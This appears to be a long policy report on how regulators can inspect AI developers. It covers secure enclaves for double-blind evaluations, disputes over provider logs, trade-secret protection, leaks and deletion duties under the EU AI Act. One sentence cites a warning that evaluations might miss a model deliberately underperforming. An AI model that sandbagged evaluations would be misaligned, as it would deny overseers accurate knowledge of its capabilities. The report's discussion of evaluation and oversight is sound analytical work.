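Inspectors also need to keep their test prompts secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this conflict a mutual privacy problem, in which one side may need information that the other has good reason to keep private.

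Until recently, either the evaluators handed over their prompts or the company handed over its weights, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Evaluators who handed over their prompts relied on contracts and on promises that the company would not log the prompts.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first attempt to protect both sides, made in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. The trial used GPT-2, by then five years old, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of secret tests. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and most of the rest was spent writing and approving the code.

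In August 2026, Google announced trials involving real confidential material. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

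Each side also had code to protect, and neither could safely approve code it couldn't read. Trask and colleagues propose that each side redact the secret parts of its code and that software check what those parts do. The redacted parts may use only approved functions, such as addition or multiplication, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Google couldn't fully meet this condition because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code would stay hidden and unchecked. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, because the build uses private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

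AVERI could reasonably accept this in a voluntary trial, but a regulator investigating Google on these terms would be relying on Google to confirm that it had not cheated. The regulator could ask for a different cloud provider and check the chip makers' signatures itself. Google might object to moving its weights to a competitor's data centre, but it would then have to explain why evaluators should trust an enclave with their secrets if Google wouldn't trust one with its weights.

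Whoever sets up the enclave can also switch it off, which is another reason for a regulator to host it. The trial ran on a single GPU, and Trask and colleagues write that the largest models will need enclaves spread over many machines. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Standard procedures might shorten the legal work and code review. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on such evaluations, partly to develop voluntary standards.

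### The dispute over logs

The EU's rules for testing models address the same problem more crudely. Article 2(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation allows the Commission to have a provider's logs switched off.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, supported this power when the Commission consulted on a draft in spring 2026. Its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), argues that without the power, a provider could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them. For example, a provider that saw hundreds of questions about one toxin could add a filter for it overnight, and the Commission would then get safe answers about that toxin without learning anything about the dangers it hadn't asked about.

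CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, wanted the Commission to delete the power to have logs switched off. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argues that companies need logs to document access and detect intruders. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against cyberattacks, so switching off logs could put a provider in breach of the Act that the Commission is enforcing. It could also break rules enforced by data protection, cybersecurity or financial regulators. The group proposed confidentiality commitments and controlled testing environments instead.

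The Commission kept the power to have logging measures disabled, but narrowed it. According to CCIA Europe, the draft also allowed the Commission to have them removed. The final text mentions only disabling them, and only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Neither Uuk nor CCIA Europe mentions such a limit in the draft, so the Commission may have added it in response to the criticism.

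The institute's concern is justified, since a company with a product to protect has a strong reason to look at the tests. But logs could also protect the Commission if a model's weights leaked during an evaluation. The company might blame the officials who had access, and logs could show whether they were responsible. A sensible compromise would let the company record who connected, when, and how much data left its network, while only the Commission records the prompts and answers.

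The Commission would find it hard to check that a company had switched off its logs, because an API looks the same with or without them. In an enclave, evaluators could check that logging was off from the hashes if they could read all the code, and the company could keep logging traffic outside the enclave. An enclave would be one form of the controlled environment that CCIA Europe asked for. If the company offered one, the Commission would struggle to argue that switching off the security logs was still necessary.

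### What a remote inspector can miss

A company could deceive a remote inspector by connecting a different model from the one it sells. Attestation solves part of this, because the signed result contains the hash of the model tested. To know that customers get the same model, the inspector also needs the hash of the model running on the machines that serve customers, or the company has to serve them from enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. The hashes should also cover the hidden instructions and filters around the model, since a company can use these to change the model's answers without changing the weights.

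Attestation is less useful for detecting a substituted dataset. It can prove that the inspector's program searched a particular set of files, but not that the developer trained the model on them. Proving that would take a dated hash of the files from before training, or repeating part of the training run. A developer could also train the model inside enclaves that record the hash of each batch of data, if it accepted the extra cost and the regulator had asked before training began.

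Attestation can't reveal a system that the inspector doesn't know about. A company could connect its main dataset and leave out a second storage account that holds pirated books, or say nothing about an earlier training run. An inspector can look for gaps by comparing the systems the company has declared with its cloud bills, storage totals and lists of user accounts. If the company pays to store 900 terabytes and has shown the inspector 400, the inspector has good reason to ask about the rest, and perhaps to visit.

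Informal records are also easy to miss. An engineer may have explained in a private chat, or on a whiteboard, why the team ignored a publisher's refusal. The AI Office can demand chat logs remotely, but it has to know the chat exists, while an official visiting the company's office can read the whiteboard.

Remote inspectors can interview staff by video, but they usually have to ask for people by name or role, so the company knows whom to prepare. They also can't tell who else is in the room. On site, an official who hears that "the data team in the next room handled that" can walk over and ask. Attestation doesn't solve these problems because it applies only to software and files.

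### What drug inspections suggest

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects drug factories around the world, has tried both methods on a large scale. It has been able to demand drug makers' records for remote review since 2012 but rarely did so before the pandemic. In March 2020 it stopped all but the most urgent visits. It then used records reviews more and added live video, teleconferences and screen-sharing.

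The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,671 FDA drug inspections in the 2019 financial year and 365 in 2021. The share that found problems serious enough for official action rose from 13% to 30%, but the number of such inspections fell from about 220 to 110. The share probably rose because more of the 2021 visits followed up a specific suspicion. The lower number suggests that the FDA missed serious problems while its inspectors stayed at home, though it may have dealt with some of them after a remote review.

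The FDA's remote reviews found problems in some companies' records that led it to put them on import alert, which can keep their products out of the United States. The agency later had to visit those companies. An AI regulator could also use remote checks to decide where to send its few inspectors.

The FDA made less use of remote assessments of drug makers once visits resumed, and GAO reports that the agency plans to keep them largely for targeted use. RAPS's *GAO calls on FDA to plan for backlog* quotes a passage, apparently from GAO, that describes the alternatives to visits as "not a comprehensive or long-term substitute". But in September 2025 the FDA finalised guidance that allows these alternatives to replace some visits before it approves a drug (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools*).

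Sidley's *US FDA Publishes Final Guidance for Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) explains that under American law a remote assessment does not count as an inspection, because an inspection requires officials to enter the premises. Some remote assessments are mandatory and others are voluntary. The AI Act, by contrast, treats remote and on-site examinations as two forms of inspection.

The FDA's checks on clinical trials are a closer match to training pipeline inspections than its drug factory inspections are, because they consist largely of comparing records. An inspector can't smell mould in a factory over a video link, but a dataset is the same when viewed remotely. GAO's *Clinical Research* reports that the FDA began using remote assessments for clinical trials to make up for fewer visits and was exploring whether to continue. The investigators who do this work still prefer to go in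 person, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies*. They may simply like the method they know, but their preference carries some weight because they have used both.

There don't seem to be any figures comparing how many violations remote and on-site inspections find at the same sites, which would be the best evidence. The FDA is running a related experiment that aims to compare about 250 unannounced factory visits with 250 announced ones in India and China. By May 2024 it had started 110 of the unannounced visits. The results should help regulators judge how much it helps to arrive unannounced, but the experiment does not include remote assessments.

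### Choosing between a visit and a connection

The FDA's experience and the limits of attestation are both reasons to combine remote and on-site inspection. Regulators can run tests and searches remotely, and visit to find out what the company has left out. The division of work below assumes that the regulator has the legal power to inspect both ways.

| Task | Best done by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
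| Running 100,000 test prompts | Connection | Officials gain nothing by being in the building |
| Testing with secret prompts | Connection to an enclave | The company can't see the prompts |
| Checking that customers get the tested model | Connection | Officials can use customer accounts or compare hashes |
| Searching a training dataset | Both | Officials confirm on site which files the training program used, then search remotely |
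| Retraining part of a run | Both | Officials secure the checkpoints on site and can follow the retraining remotely |
| Interviewing engineers | Both | First questions in person, follow-up by video |
| Finding undeclared systems | Both | Bills and account lists show gaps, and a visit can explain them |
| Recovering deleted files from laptops | Visit | Officials need the device |
| Reading notebooks and whiteboards | Visit | The company is unlikely to upload them |
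| Checking an enclave's hardware for tampering | Visit | Someone who has tampered with the machine can forge its attestation |
| Watching for changes after a visit | Connection | Officials can compare hashes every week at little cost |

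## How are trade secrets protected, and can a company refuse access?

A company can rarely refuse inspectors access just because the information is a trade secret. Under EU law, officials are expected to read trade secrets but forbidden to pass them on. Most disputes are therefore about who may read a document, where, and how much of it.

### Who has to keep the secrets

Article 78(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the European Commission, the national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets they obtain, including source code. They must also keep secret anything whose disclosure would undermine an inspection, harm legal proceedings or endanger national security. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus left it unchanged.

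Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive makes an exception for people who reveal a trade secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, to exercise their freedom of expression, or for a few other legitimate reasons. An engineer who told a newspaper that her employer had trained a model on stolen medical records could probably rely on it. An official who leaked the same fact would have more trouble, because officials have separate duties of secrecy. Article 78(4) of the AI Act also lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, so an authority could warn parents about a dangerous chatbot even if the warning revealed something about how the chatbot worked.

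Officials who obtain a company's secrets can sometimes share them with other authorities. According to the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the duty of confidentiality is meant to help authorities trust each other enough to cooperate. When the AI Office uses outside experts to monitor an AI system, it has to share what it learns with the relevant national authorities. The Commission and member states may also send confidential information to regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

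Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and use their powers. For example, an official checking whether a developer obeyed robots.txt would not need the model's weights. The authority first decides what is necessary, and a company that disagrees has to persuade it or go to court.

Individual officials have their own duty of secrecy. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU staff from disclosing professional secrets, particularly information about companies, even after they leave their jobs. Article 54(2) of the GDPR puts a similar duty on the staff of data protection authorities. An official who joins an AI company may use general experience of inspections there, but may not tell the new employer which data mixture a competitor used.

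Under Article 3 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, outside experts who test models for the Commission must also comply with Article 339. They must declare their interests and maintain security procedures, which the Commission must assess before it appoints them, although the regulation sets no minimum standard. The Commission must also consider earlier evaluations they did for it when it judges their independence. It can dismiss an expert who stops protecting secrets or whose independence comes into serious doubt. A provider's objection is grounds for dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. A company that only suspects an expert of being close to a competitor will find it hard to meet that standard.

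### One document's path through a case

Suppose the Commission opens proceedings against developer A, which claims that no filter could have removed the content of every publisher that opted out. Developer B, a competitor, voluntarily sends the Commission a document describing its own filter, including the thresholds. Developer A wants to read the document.

The Commission tells B that A's side may get access to the document. Because B supplied it voluntarily, the implementing regulation treats B as having agreed to that access. The Commission can then set B a deadline to mark the secret passages, justify each one, and supply a non-confidential version with those passages blacked out. B also has to describe what it removed, for example "the minimum quality score for a web page". If B misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the whole document as not confidential.

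A company can't see the file until the Commission sends it preliminary findings. It can then request access, and it receives redacted copies of all the documents the findings mention.

A's outside advisers can see more through a confidentiality ring, a small group of named lawyers, economists and technical experts who don't work for A. They can normally read the whole file unredacted, either electronically or at the Commission's offices, and check whether the redacted passages would help A's defence, but they can't tell A what those passages contain. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the ring, if disclosure would harm B more than it would help A defend itself. The Commission's internal documents and its correspondence with national authorities also stay closed.

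If A's technical expert discovers that B's filter missed a third of the opted-out pages, A will want to use that finding. The expert has one week after getting access to request a version that A can read, and must show that A can't properly defend itself without it. A week is very little time to find the important passages in a file of several thousand documents.

Members of the ring must tell the Commission if they take a job with A or one of its competitors during the investigation or the three years after it. They must also confirm that they no longer have the documents. The regulation doesn't forbid them from taking the job, and an expert who has returned every file may still remember B's thresholds.

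The Commission may also decide that a passage isn't secret, perhaps because B has published the same threshold in a paper, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. Under Article 9(6), B then has one week to object. If B objects, the Commission can still order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week after notifying B before disclosing the passage. B can use that week to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision. The wait reflects *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before handing over documents the company considers secret.

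These detailed rules cover cases against providers of general-purpose models. For AI systems, Article 75d provides for "negotiated disclosure", in which the parties agree on the terms of access, and the AI Office sets them if they can't agree. The Commission may adopt more detailed rules for this procedure. Until it does, a company can't know in advance how the Office will protect its documents.

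The last stage is publication. When the AI Office publishes a decision about an AI system, it must name the companies and any penalties while respecting confidential information. The implementing regulation does not require decisions about general-purpose models to be published, but it lets the Commission set a deadline for companies to mark secrets in a decision, so the Commission probably expects to publish some.

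Redaction can fail for simple reasons. In its 2007 case against the grocery chain Whole Foods, the US Federal Trade Commission filed a court document with black bars over confidential business information. The text remained in the file under the bars, and anyone could copy it out.

### Requests from the public

EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law. The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company wanted the file of a cartel case to claim damages. The Court of Justice let the Commission presume harm from release without examining every document. A court might well extend this presumption to AI Act files since, like cartel files, they have special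 rules about who may read them.

Companies can't count on it, though. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the same court allowed the European Medicines Agency to release a report on a clinical trial. The drug company had claimed that the whole report was confidential, but had not shown how releasing particular passages would harm it. An AI developer that claims all its training documentation is secret could lose in the same way. If a national authority holds the document, national freedom-of-information law applies instead, so the result may depend on the country.

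### The consultation of April 2026

The Commission published a draft of its implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The main argument was about access at the level of a provider's own employees. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected on the first day that this standard would vary from provider to provider, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine ai model providers* (2026). A company that lets few employees see its weights could then face a narrower inspection than one that lets hundreds see them. The difference would probably be small, since somebody at every developer can access the weights.

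BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to drop employee-level access, arguing that nothing tied it to the purpose of an evaluation. It also wanted source code and weights removed from the list. The Act names source code, so an implementing regulation could hardly have removed access to it.

BSA had a better case on weights. It argued that regulators expect developers to guard weights closely, and that a European demand for them would encourage similar demands from countries with weaker security or hostile interests. It proposed supervised connections, joint tests or secure environments in which the developer keeps custody of the weights. This is compatible with the final text, which lets the Commission demand "access" to weights, not necessarily a copy, and requires its decision to specify the conditions.

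CCIA Europe (2026) was more worried about leaks. It pointed out that one expert could test the models of several competing companies and pass on secrets without meaning to. It also complained that the Commission had too much freedom to decide what to redact, and that one week was too short to object to many disclosures at once.

The Future of Life Institute supported the broad access powers. In the institute's response, Uuk cited METR's warning, from its test of OpenAI's o3 model, that its methods would not reliably reveal a model that deliberately underperformed. But he also wanted stricter rules for experts, covering research funding, advisory posts and access to computing power as well as contracts. Those rules would presumably have covered the free use of OpenAI's models that METR accepted for its 2026 investigation.

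Very strict rules could leave the Commission with hardly any experts, so Uuk proposed a transition period. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from AI companies as long as they cut their current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. The European Medicines Agency already looks back three years at its experts' jobs in the drug industry, and the European Food Safety Authority looks back five years at a wider range of interests.

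| Request | Made by | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Remove access to weights and source code | BSA | Refused |
| Remove employee-level access | BSA, CCIA Europe | Refused; the text adds that access is not limited to this level |
| Tie access to the purpose of the evaluation | BSA | Partly accepted: access must be "appropriate to the objectives" |
| Let providers object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Partly accepted: they can send reasons, and the Commission decides |
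| Deal with experts who test several competitors' models | CCIA Europe | Partly accepted: earlier evaluations count when the Commission judges independence |
| Make experts declare interests, and dismiss those who lose their independence | Uuk | Mostly accepted: they must declare, and the Commission may dismiss them |
| Stop experts from joining a provider for 12 months afterwards | Uuk | Refused |
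| Allow extensions of the one-week limit for objections | CCIA Europe | Not added to the article on objections |
| Give companies at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe | Partly accepted: at least 21 days, up from 14 |
| Publish summaries of what evaluations find | Uuk | Refused |

On access, the industry groups won only the word "appropriate", which is weaker than the "necessary and proportionate" that BSA had asked for. But an implementing regulation can't override the Act, so the "strictly necessary" limit in Article 78(2) still applies, and a provider can cite it against an excessive demand. The limit on switching off logs was not a concession, because the draft quoted by PPC Land already contained it.

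### Grounds for refusal

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR lets a company turn inspectors away because they would see a trade secret. Article 78 requires officials to protect source code, which would make little sense if companies could withhold it from them. A confidentiality clause in a contract isn't grounds for refusal either. If a publisher licensed its archive on condition that nobody else could see it, the developer still has to show the archive to an authority that lawfully demands it.

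The Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. She asked how the check worked, and the credit agency said its method was secret. The Court of Justice held that the agency had to give the information it claimed was secret to the data protection authority or a national court, which would then decide how much of it she could see.

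*SEP v Commission* (1994), a competition case, concerned the fear that a regulator would pass on a company's secret. SEP, a company owned by Dutch electricity producers, refused to give the Commission its gas contract with the Norwegian supplier Statoil. The Commission would normally have sent a copy to the Dutch authorities, and the Dutch state had an interest in Statoil's competitor Gasunie. The Court of Justice ruled that SEP had to hand over the contract, but that the Commission had to issue a reasoned decision, which SEP could challenge, before sending the contract to the Dutch authorities. An AI developer could raise the same objection if the AI Office planned to share the developer's data mixture with a country that owned part of a rival.

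Courts can also change how an authority reads sensitive material. In 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook to produce documents containing certain search terms, including ordinary phrases such as "big question". Facebook objected that these documents would include employees' medical and family information. The president of the General Court ordered that such documents be placed in a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them in front of Facebook's lawyers before adding any to the file. In 2023 the court rejected Facebook's challenge to the request itself.

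Some objections do succeed. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire to a cement maker because the Commission's reasons were so vague that the company couldn't tell what it was suspected of. A request for "all information about training" with no stated purpose could be challenged on the same ground. Under EU competition law, a company can also withhold confidential advice it received from independent outside lawyers, and it doesn't have to give answers that admit an offence. The court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010) that advice from in-house lawyers isn't protected. If the AI Office follows these rules, it could read an in-house lawyer's memo warning that the company had ignored publishers' opt-outs.

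A company may also be unable to provide access. BSA notes that providers often host models on another company's cloud and may have no right to let officials into it. An open model could be running on thousands of machines that its developer doesn't know about. Officials then have reason to ask the cloud company for access, but these limits do not excuse the developer from providing access to what it does control.

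All of these objections are weaker because challenging a decision in an EU court doesn't automatically suspend it. The company has to ask for suspension separately and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. It would have a much better argument for suspending a demand to copy the weights than a demand to examine them on its own machines, because a court can't undo a leak. A company is usually safest if it offers a secure way to answer the regulator's question and challenges only demands that go beyond that question.

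### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict governments' access to source code. Article 19.16 of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, published by Global Affairs Canada, bars the three countries from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. The ban also covers algorithms written in that code.

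The second paragraph makes an exception for regulators and courts. They may order a company to preserve source code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as they protect it against unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian inspector could therefore demand an American developer's filter code in a case about that developer, but a Canadian law requiring every foreign developer to file its code before launch would probably break the rule.

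Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, argues that the exception may come too late, since a regulator may need the code to find out whether there is anything to investigate. The exception also mentions inspections and examinations, so it is somewhat broader than this criticism suggests. A planned inspection of one company might qualify even if the regulator has no suspicions about it. It is less clear whether a regulator could use the exception to inspect the whole industry at once.

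CCIA (2025), the American parent of CCIA Europe, defends the North American agreement's digital rules as durable and flexible, and points out that later agreements between other countries have copied many of them. But Tech Policy Press' *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code* counts source-code clauses in only 12 of 181 agreements with digital trade terms, including some recent EU agreements. The North American agreement does not bind the EU, so an American developer can't use it against the AI Office. Its source-code clause also mentions neither datasets nor weights. A company could try to argue that weights are an algorithm, but they are numbers that a program produces in training, not source code that someone writes.

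### The fight over trading firms' code

A decade ago, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures markets, sought routine access to source code through a proposed rule called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* explains that the rule would have required firms using automated trading to archive their source code and let the agency's staff inspect it without a subpoena. A trading firm's code can contain its whole strategy, so a leak could let competitors copy the strategy or trade against it.

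In 2016 the CFTC approved a revised version of its proposed Regulation AT by two votes to one. The revised version still did not require a subpoena for source code, as the CFTC notes in its later withdrawal. The dissenter, J. Christopher Giancarlo, cited the Bill of Rights, English common law and Benjamin Franklin, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Pushes Forward with Reg AT, Source Code Provision as Giancarlo Dissents*. The agency abandoned the rule on 25 June 2020 by three votes to two, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020). In FIA's *CFTC withdraws reg, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*, commissioner Brian Quintenz calls the demand for code "likely unconstitutional".

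No court ever ruled on this, so Quintenz's view remains an opinion. The dispute was only about obtaining source code without a subpoena. The CFTC could obtain it with one before the proposal and still can. A firm that receives a subpoena can refuse and argue its case before a judge while the code is still on its own servers. If Congress created an AI inspectorate, developers would probably fight hardest for the same chance to argue in court before handing over code.

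### Trade secrets as property

American companies can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and could publish some of it.

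The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so using or disclosing data from those years in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 companies knew in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto could then decide whether to seek approval on those terms, so it had no claim. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only seek compensation afterwards and couldn't block the law.

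The argument is therefore much stronger against publication than against inspection. A secret keeps most of its value if a few officials read it and keep it confidential. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because publication would have destroyed the manufacturers' secrets.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing the argument against AB 2013, the California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Its complaint says the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, according to Goodwin's *xAI Challenges California's Training Data* (2026). xAI argues that it invests heavily in finding good data and that this data gives its models an advantage. LawAI reports that the suit also attacks the law as compelled speech and as unconstitutionally vague.

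In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its takings claim too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports. xAI first had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret, which is difficult when the law requires only a high-level summary. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing. It describes another argument as more promising: AB 2013 also covers models released before it passed, whose developers couldn't have known they would have to disclose anything. This would fit *Monsanto*, where the timing of the legal promise decided the case.

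xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a policy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026. The March ruling was only about whether to suspend the law, so xAI could still win with better evidence. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts are more concerned about the argument on compelled speech, since a broad ruling could undermine other disclosure laws. A victory on takings alone would do little to stop an inspector who reads training data in confidence.

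### Can regulators keep what they collect safe?

Hackers have stolen companies' secrets from regulators before. In December 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and accessed documents about the Covid-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Some of the documents appeared online the next month, and the agency said that someone had altered part of the material first. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and stole company earnings reports before their release. Traders used the reports to make at least $4.1 million.

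Staff can also release data by mistake. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that included a hidden sheet listing the surname, rank or grade, and workplace of all of the service's nearly 9,500 officers and staff. An AI regulator that answers such requests from a computer holding training data could make the same kind of mistake.

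AI developers lose secrets too, so these cases don't show that regulators are worse at security than companies. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The leak followed access that Meta had approved, so it is still a warning about sharing weights with outside experts.

Weights are also more attractive to thieves than most documents in a regulator's files. BSA cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that listed 38 ways to attack them, and notes that hostile governments would be interested. A regulator that supervises a few developers could end up holding all of their best models in one place.

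Article 78(2) requires "adequate and effective" cybersecurity but doesn't define the phrase. CCIA Europe wanted a provision modelled on the GDPR's security rules. The final regulation extends Article 78(2) to outside experts but adds no specific standard for the Commission. A separate 2023 EU regulation requires EU institutions to manage their cybersecurity risks, though it was not written with model weights in mind.

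Trade secrets are safest when regulators leave weights and datasets on the company's machines or in an enclave. If a regulator must hold a copy, the company could reasonably ask it to encrypt the copy, keep it on a computer with no internet connection, and list the people who may open it. These requests are hard to dismiss as obstruction if the company offers access at the same time.

### After a leak

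A company whose secrets leak from the Commission can claim damages in the EU's General Court under Article 340 of the Treaty. It has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, actual damage, and a direct link between the two. That would be fairly simple if an official emailed the company's filter code to a competitor. It would be much harder after a hack. A regulator with good security can still be hacked, so the company would have to show that the Commission's precautions were seriously inadequate, and the Commission would hold most of the evidence.

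*Adams v Commission* (1985) shows that such claims can succeed. Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had secretly given documents about its unlawful sales practices to the Commission. The Commission passed copies to Roche, which used them to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable for breaching its duty of confidentiality, but awarded Adams only half of his damages because he hadn't warned the Commission that the documents could identify him and had gone back to Switzerland despite the risk. A company that hands over secrets without marking them might also lose part of its compensation.

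The company can also sue whoever uses the secret. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, a court can order a competitor to stop using a leaked filter and to pay damages, if the competitor knew or should have known where it came from. This works against an established business that the company can locate, but does little against thousands of anonymous people who have downloaded a model's weights.

In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The company can't sue under that criminal law, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), but it can ask a court to review a planned release. If the government has already published the secret, the company may be able to claim compensation under *Monsanto*. It would then have to estimate what the secret was worth before publication and persuade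 a judge that the law had promised to keep it confidential.

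## What must the regulator delete when a case closes?

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires a regulator to delete a company's data once it is "no longer needed for the purpose for which it was obtained", but the Act sets no date for this. The regulator may stop needing a copied hard drive long before the case closes, for example once officials have searched it and selected the documents they want. It may also need some data for years after the case closes, because the company can challenge the decision in court.

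### Who has to delete, and what

The duty to delete in Article 78(2) binds the authorities that apply the Act, including the European Commission and the national market surveillance authorities. Article 78(1) requires an outside expert who tests a model to keep its secrets, but Article 78(2) alone doesn't clearly require the expert to delete anything.

Article 3(4) of the European Commission's implementing regulation fills most of this gap by applying Article 78(2) to the experts who test general-purpose models. In its *Consultation Response* (2026) on the draft, CCIA Europe asked for strict deletion requirements at the end of an expert's contract. The final text requires deletion but doesn't set that deadline, so an expert could keep a copy after the contract ended, perhaps to answer questions in court. Experts must also keep sensitive information available to the Commission, so they can't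 erase everything on their last day. A contract could settle this by requiring them to hand over their results and then delete their copies by a fixed date.

Article 3(4) does not cover the experts and auditors who help the AI Office inspect AI systems, because it mentions only appointments under Article 92. The Office would have to put a deletion duty in their contracts.

Article 78(2) requires authorities to delete "the data collected", which is not limited to personal data and so includes weights, source code and filter settings. Whether it also includes material that officials produce themselves is less clear, because the same sentence uses a broader phrase, "the information and data obtained", for what authorities must protect. The Commission could argue that its test scores and interview notes are not "data collected". A company could reply that a note quoting its filter thresholds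 contains data it handed over. A sensible reading would let the Commission keep its analysis but require it to remove the copied passages, though no court has ruled on this.

### When the need ends

Article 75a(8), added by the EU's Digital Omnibus, lets the AI Office use what it collects about AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. This allows more uses than Article 78(2), which refers to the purpose for which the authority obtained the data. Suppose the Office obtains an image generator's filter code to check whether the developer removed abuse images, then closes the case but wants to keep the code in case it investigates the developer's chatbot next year. The Office should delete the code, because it did not obtain it for a case that may never happen. If the chatbot case were already open, Article 75a(8) would probably let the Office use the code there.

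The company should keep a record of the purpose the Office states during an inspection, since that record is the best evidence of when the Office stopped needing the material it collected.

The Commission can reopen a closed case, which makes it harder to tell when the case has ended. Under Article 6 of the implementing regulation, the Commission closes proceedings against a model provider if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen them if, for example, the provider breaks its commitments, the closing decision relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The article sets no deadline for reopening and allows reasons beyond those it lists. CCIA Europe complained that the draft would create "a permanent state of legal uncertainty" and wanted the Commission to reopen cases only for significant new evidence.

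The possibility of reopening a case does not by itself justify keeping data, because the Commission would then never have to delete anything. It can reasonably keep what it would need to recognise a ground for reopening. To show that a provider misled it, for instance, the Commission needs the provider's answers and a record of what the Commission relied on, but not a copy of the weights.

For AI systems, Article 75b provides for reopening cases that ended with binding commitments. Article 75c(9), which covers cases the Office closes because it found no grounds for a decision, doesn't mention reopening. A company whose case closes this way therefore has a stronger claim to prompt deletion than one that made commitments.

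The Commission must also keep evidence that helps the company, because a court could annul its decision if it deletes that evidence too early. Once the Commission has sent preliminary findings, the company's outside advisers can normally see the whole file through a confidentiality ring. If officials ran 40 tests and the findings cite the five that the model failed, the advisers will want to see the other 35. In *Solvay v Commission* (2011), a competition case about soda ash, the Commission had lost part of its file. The Court of Justice annulled the decision because Solvay might have found something useful for its defence in the missing documents.

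### A worked timeline

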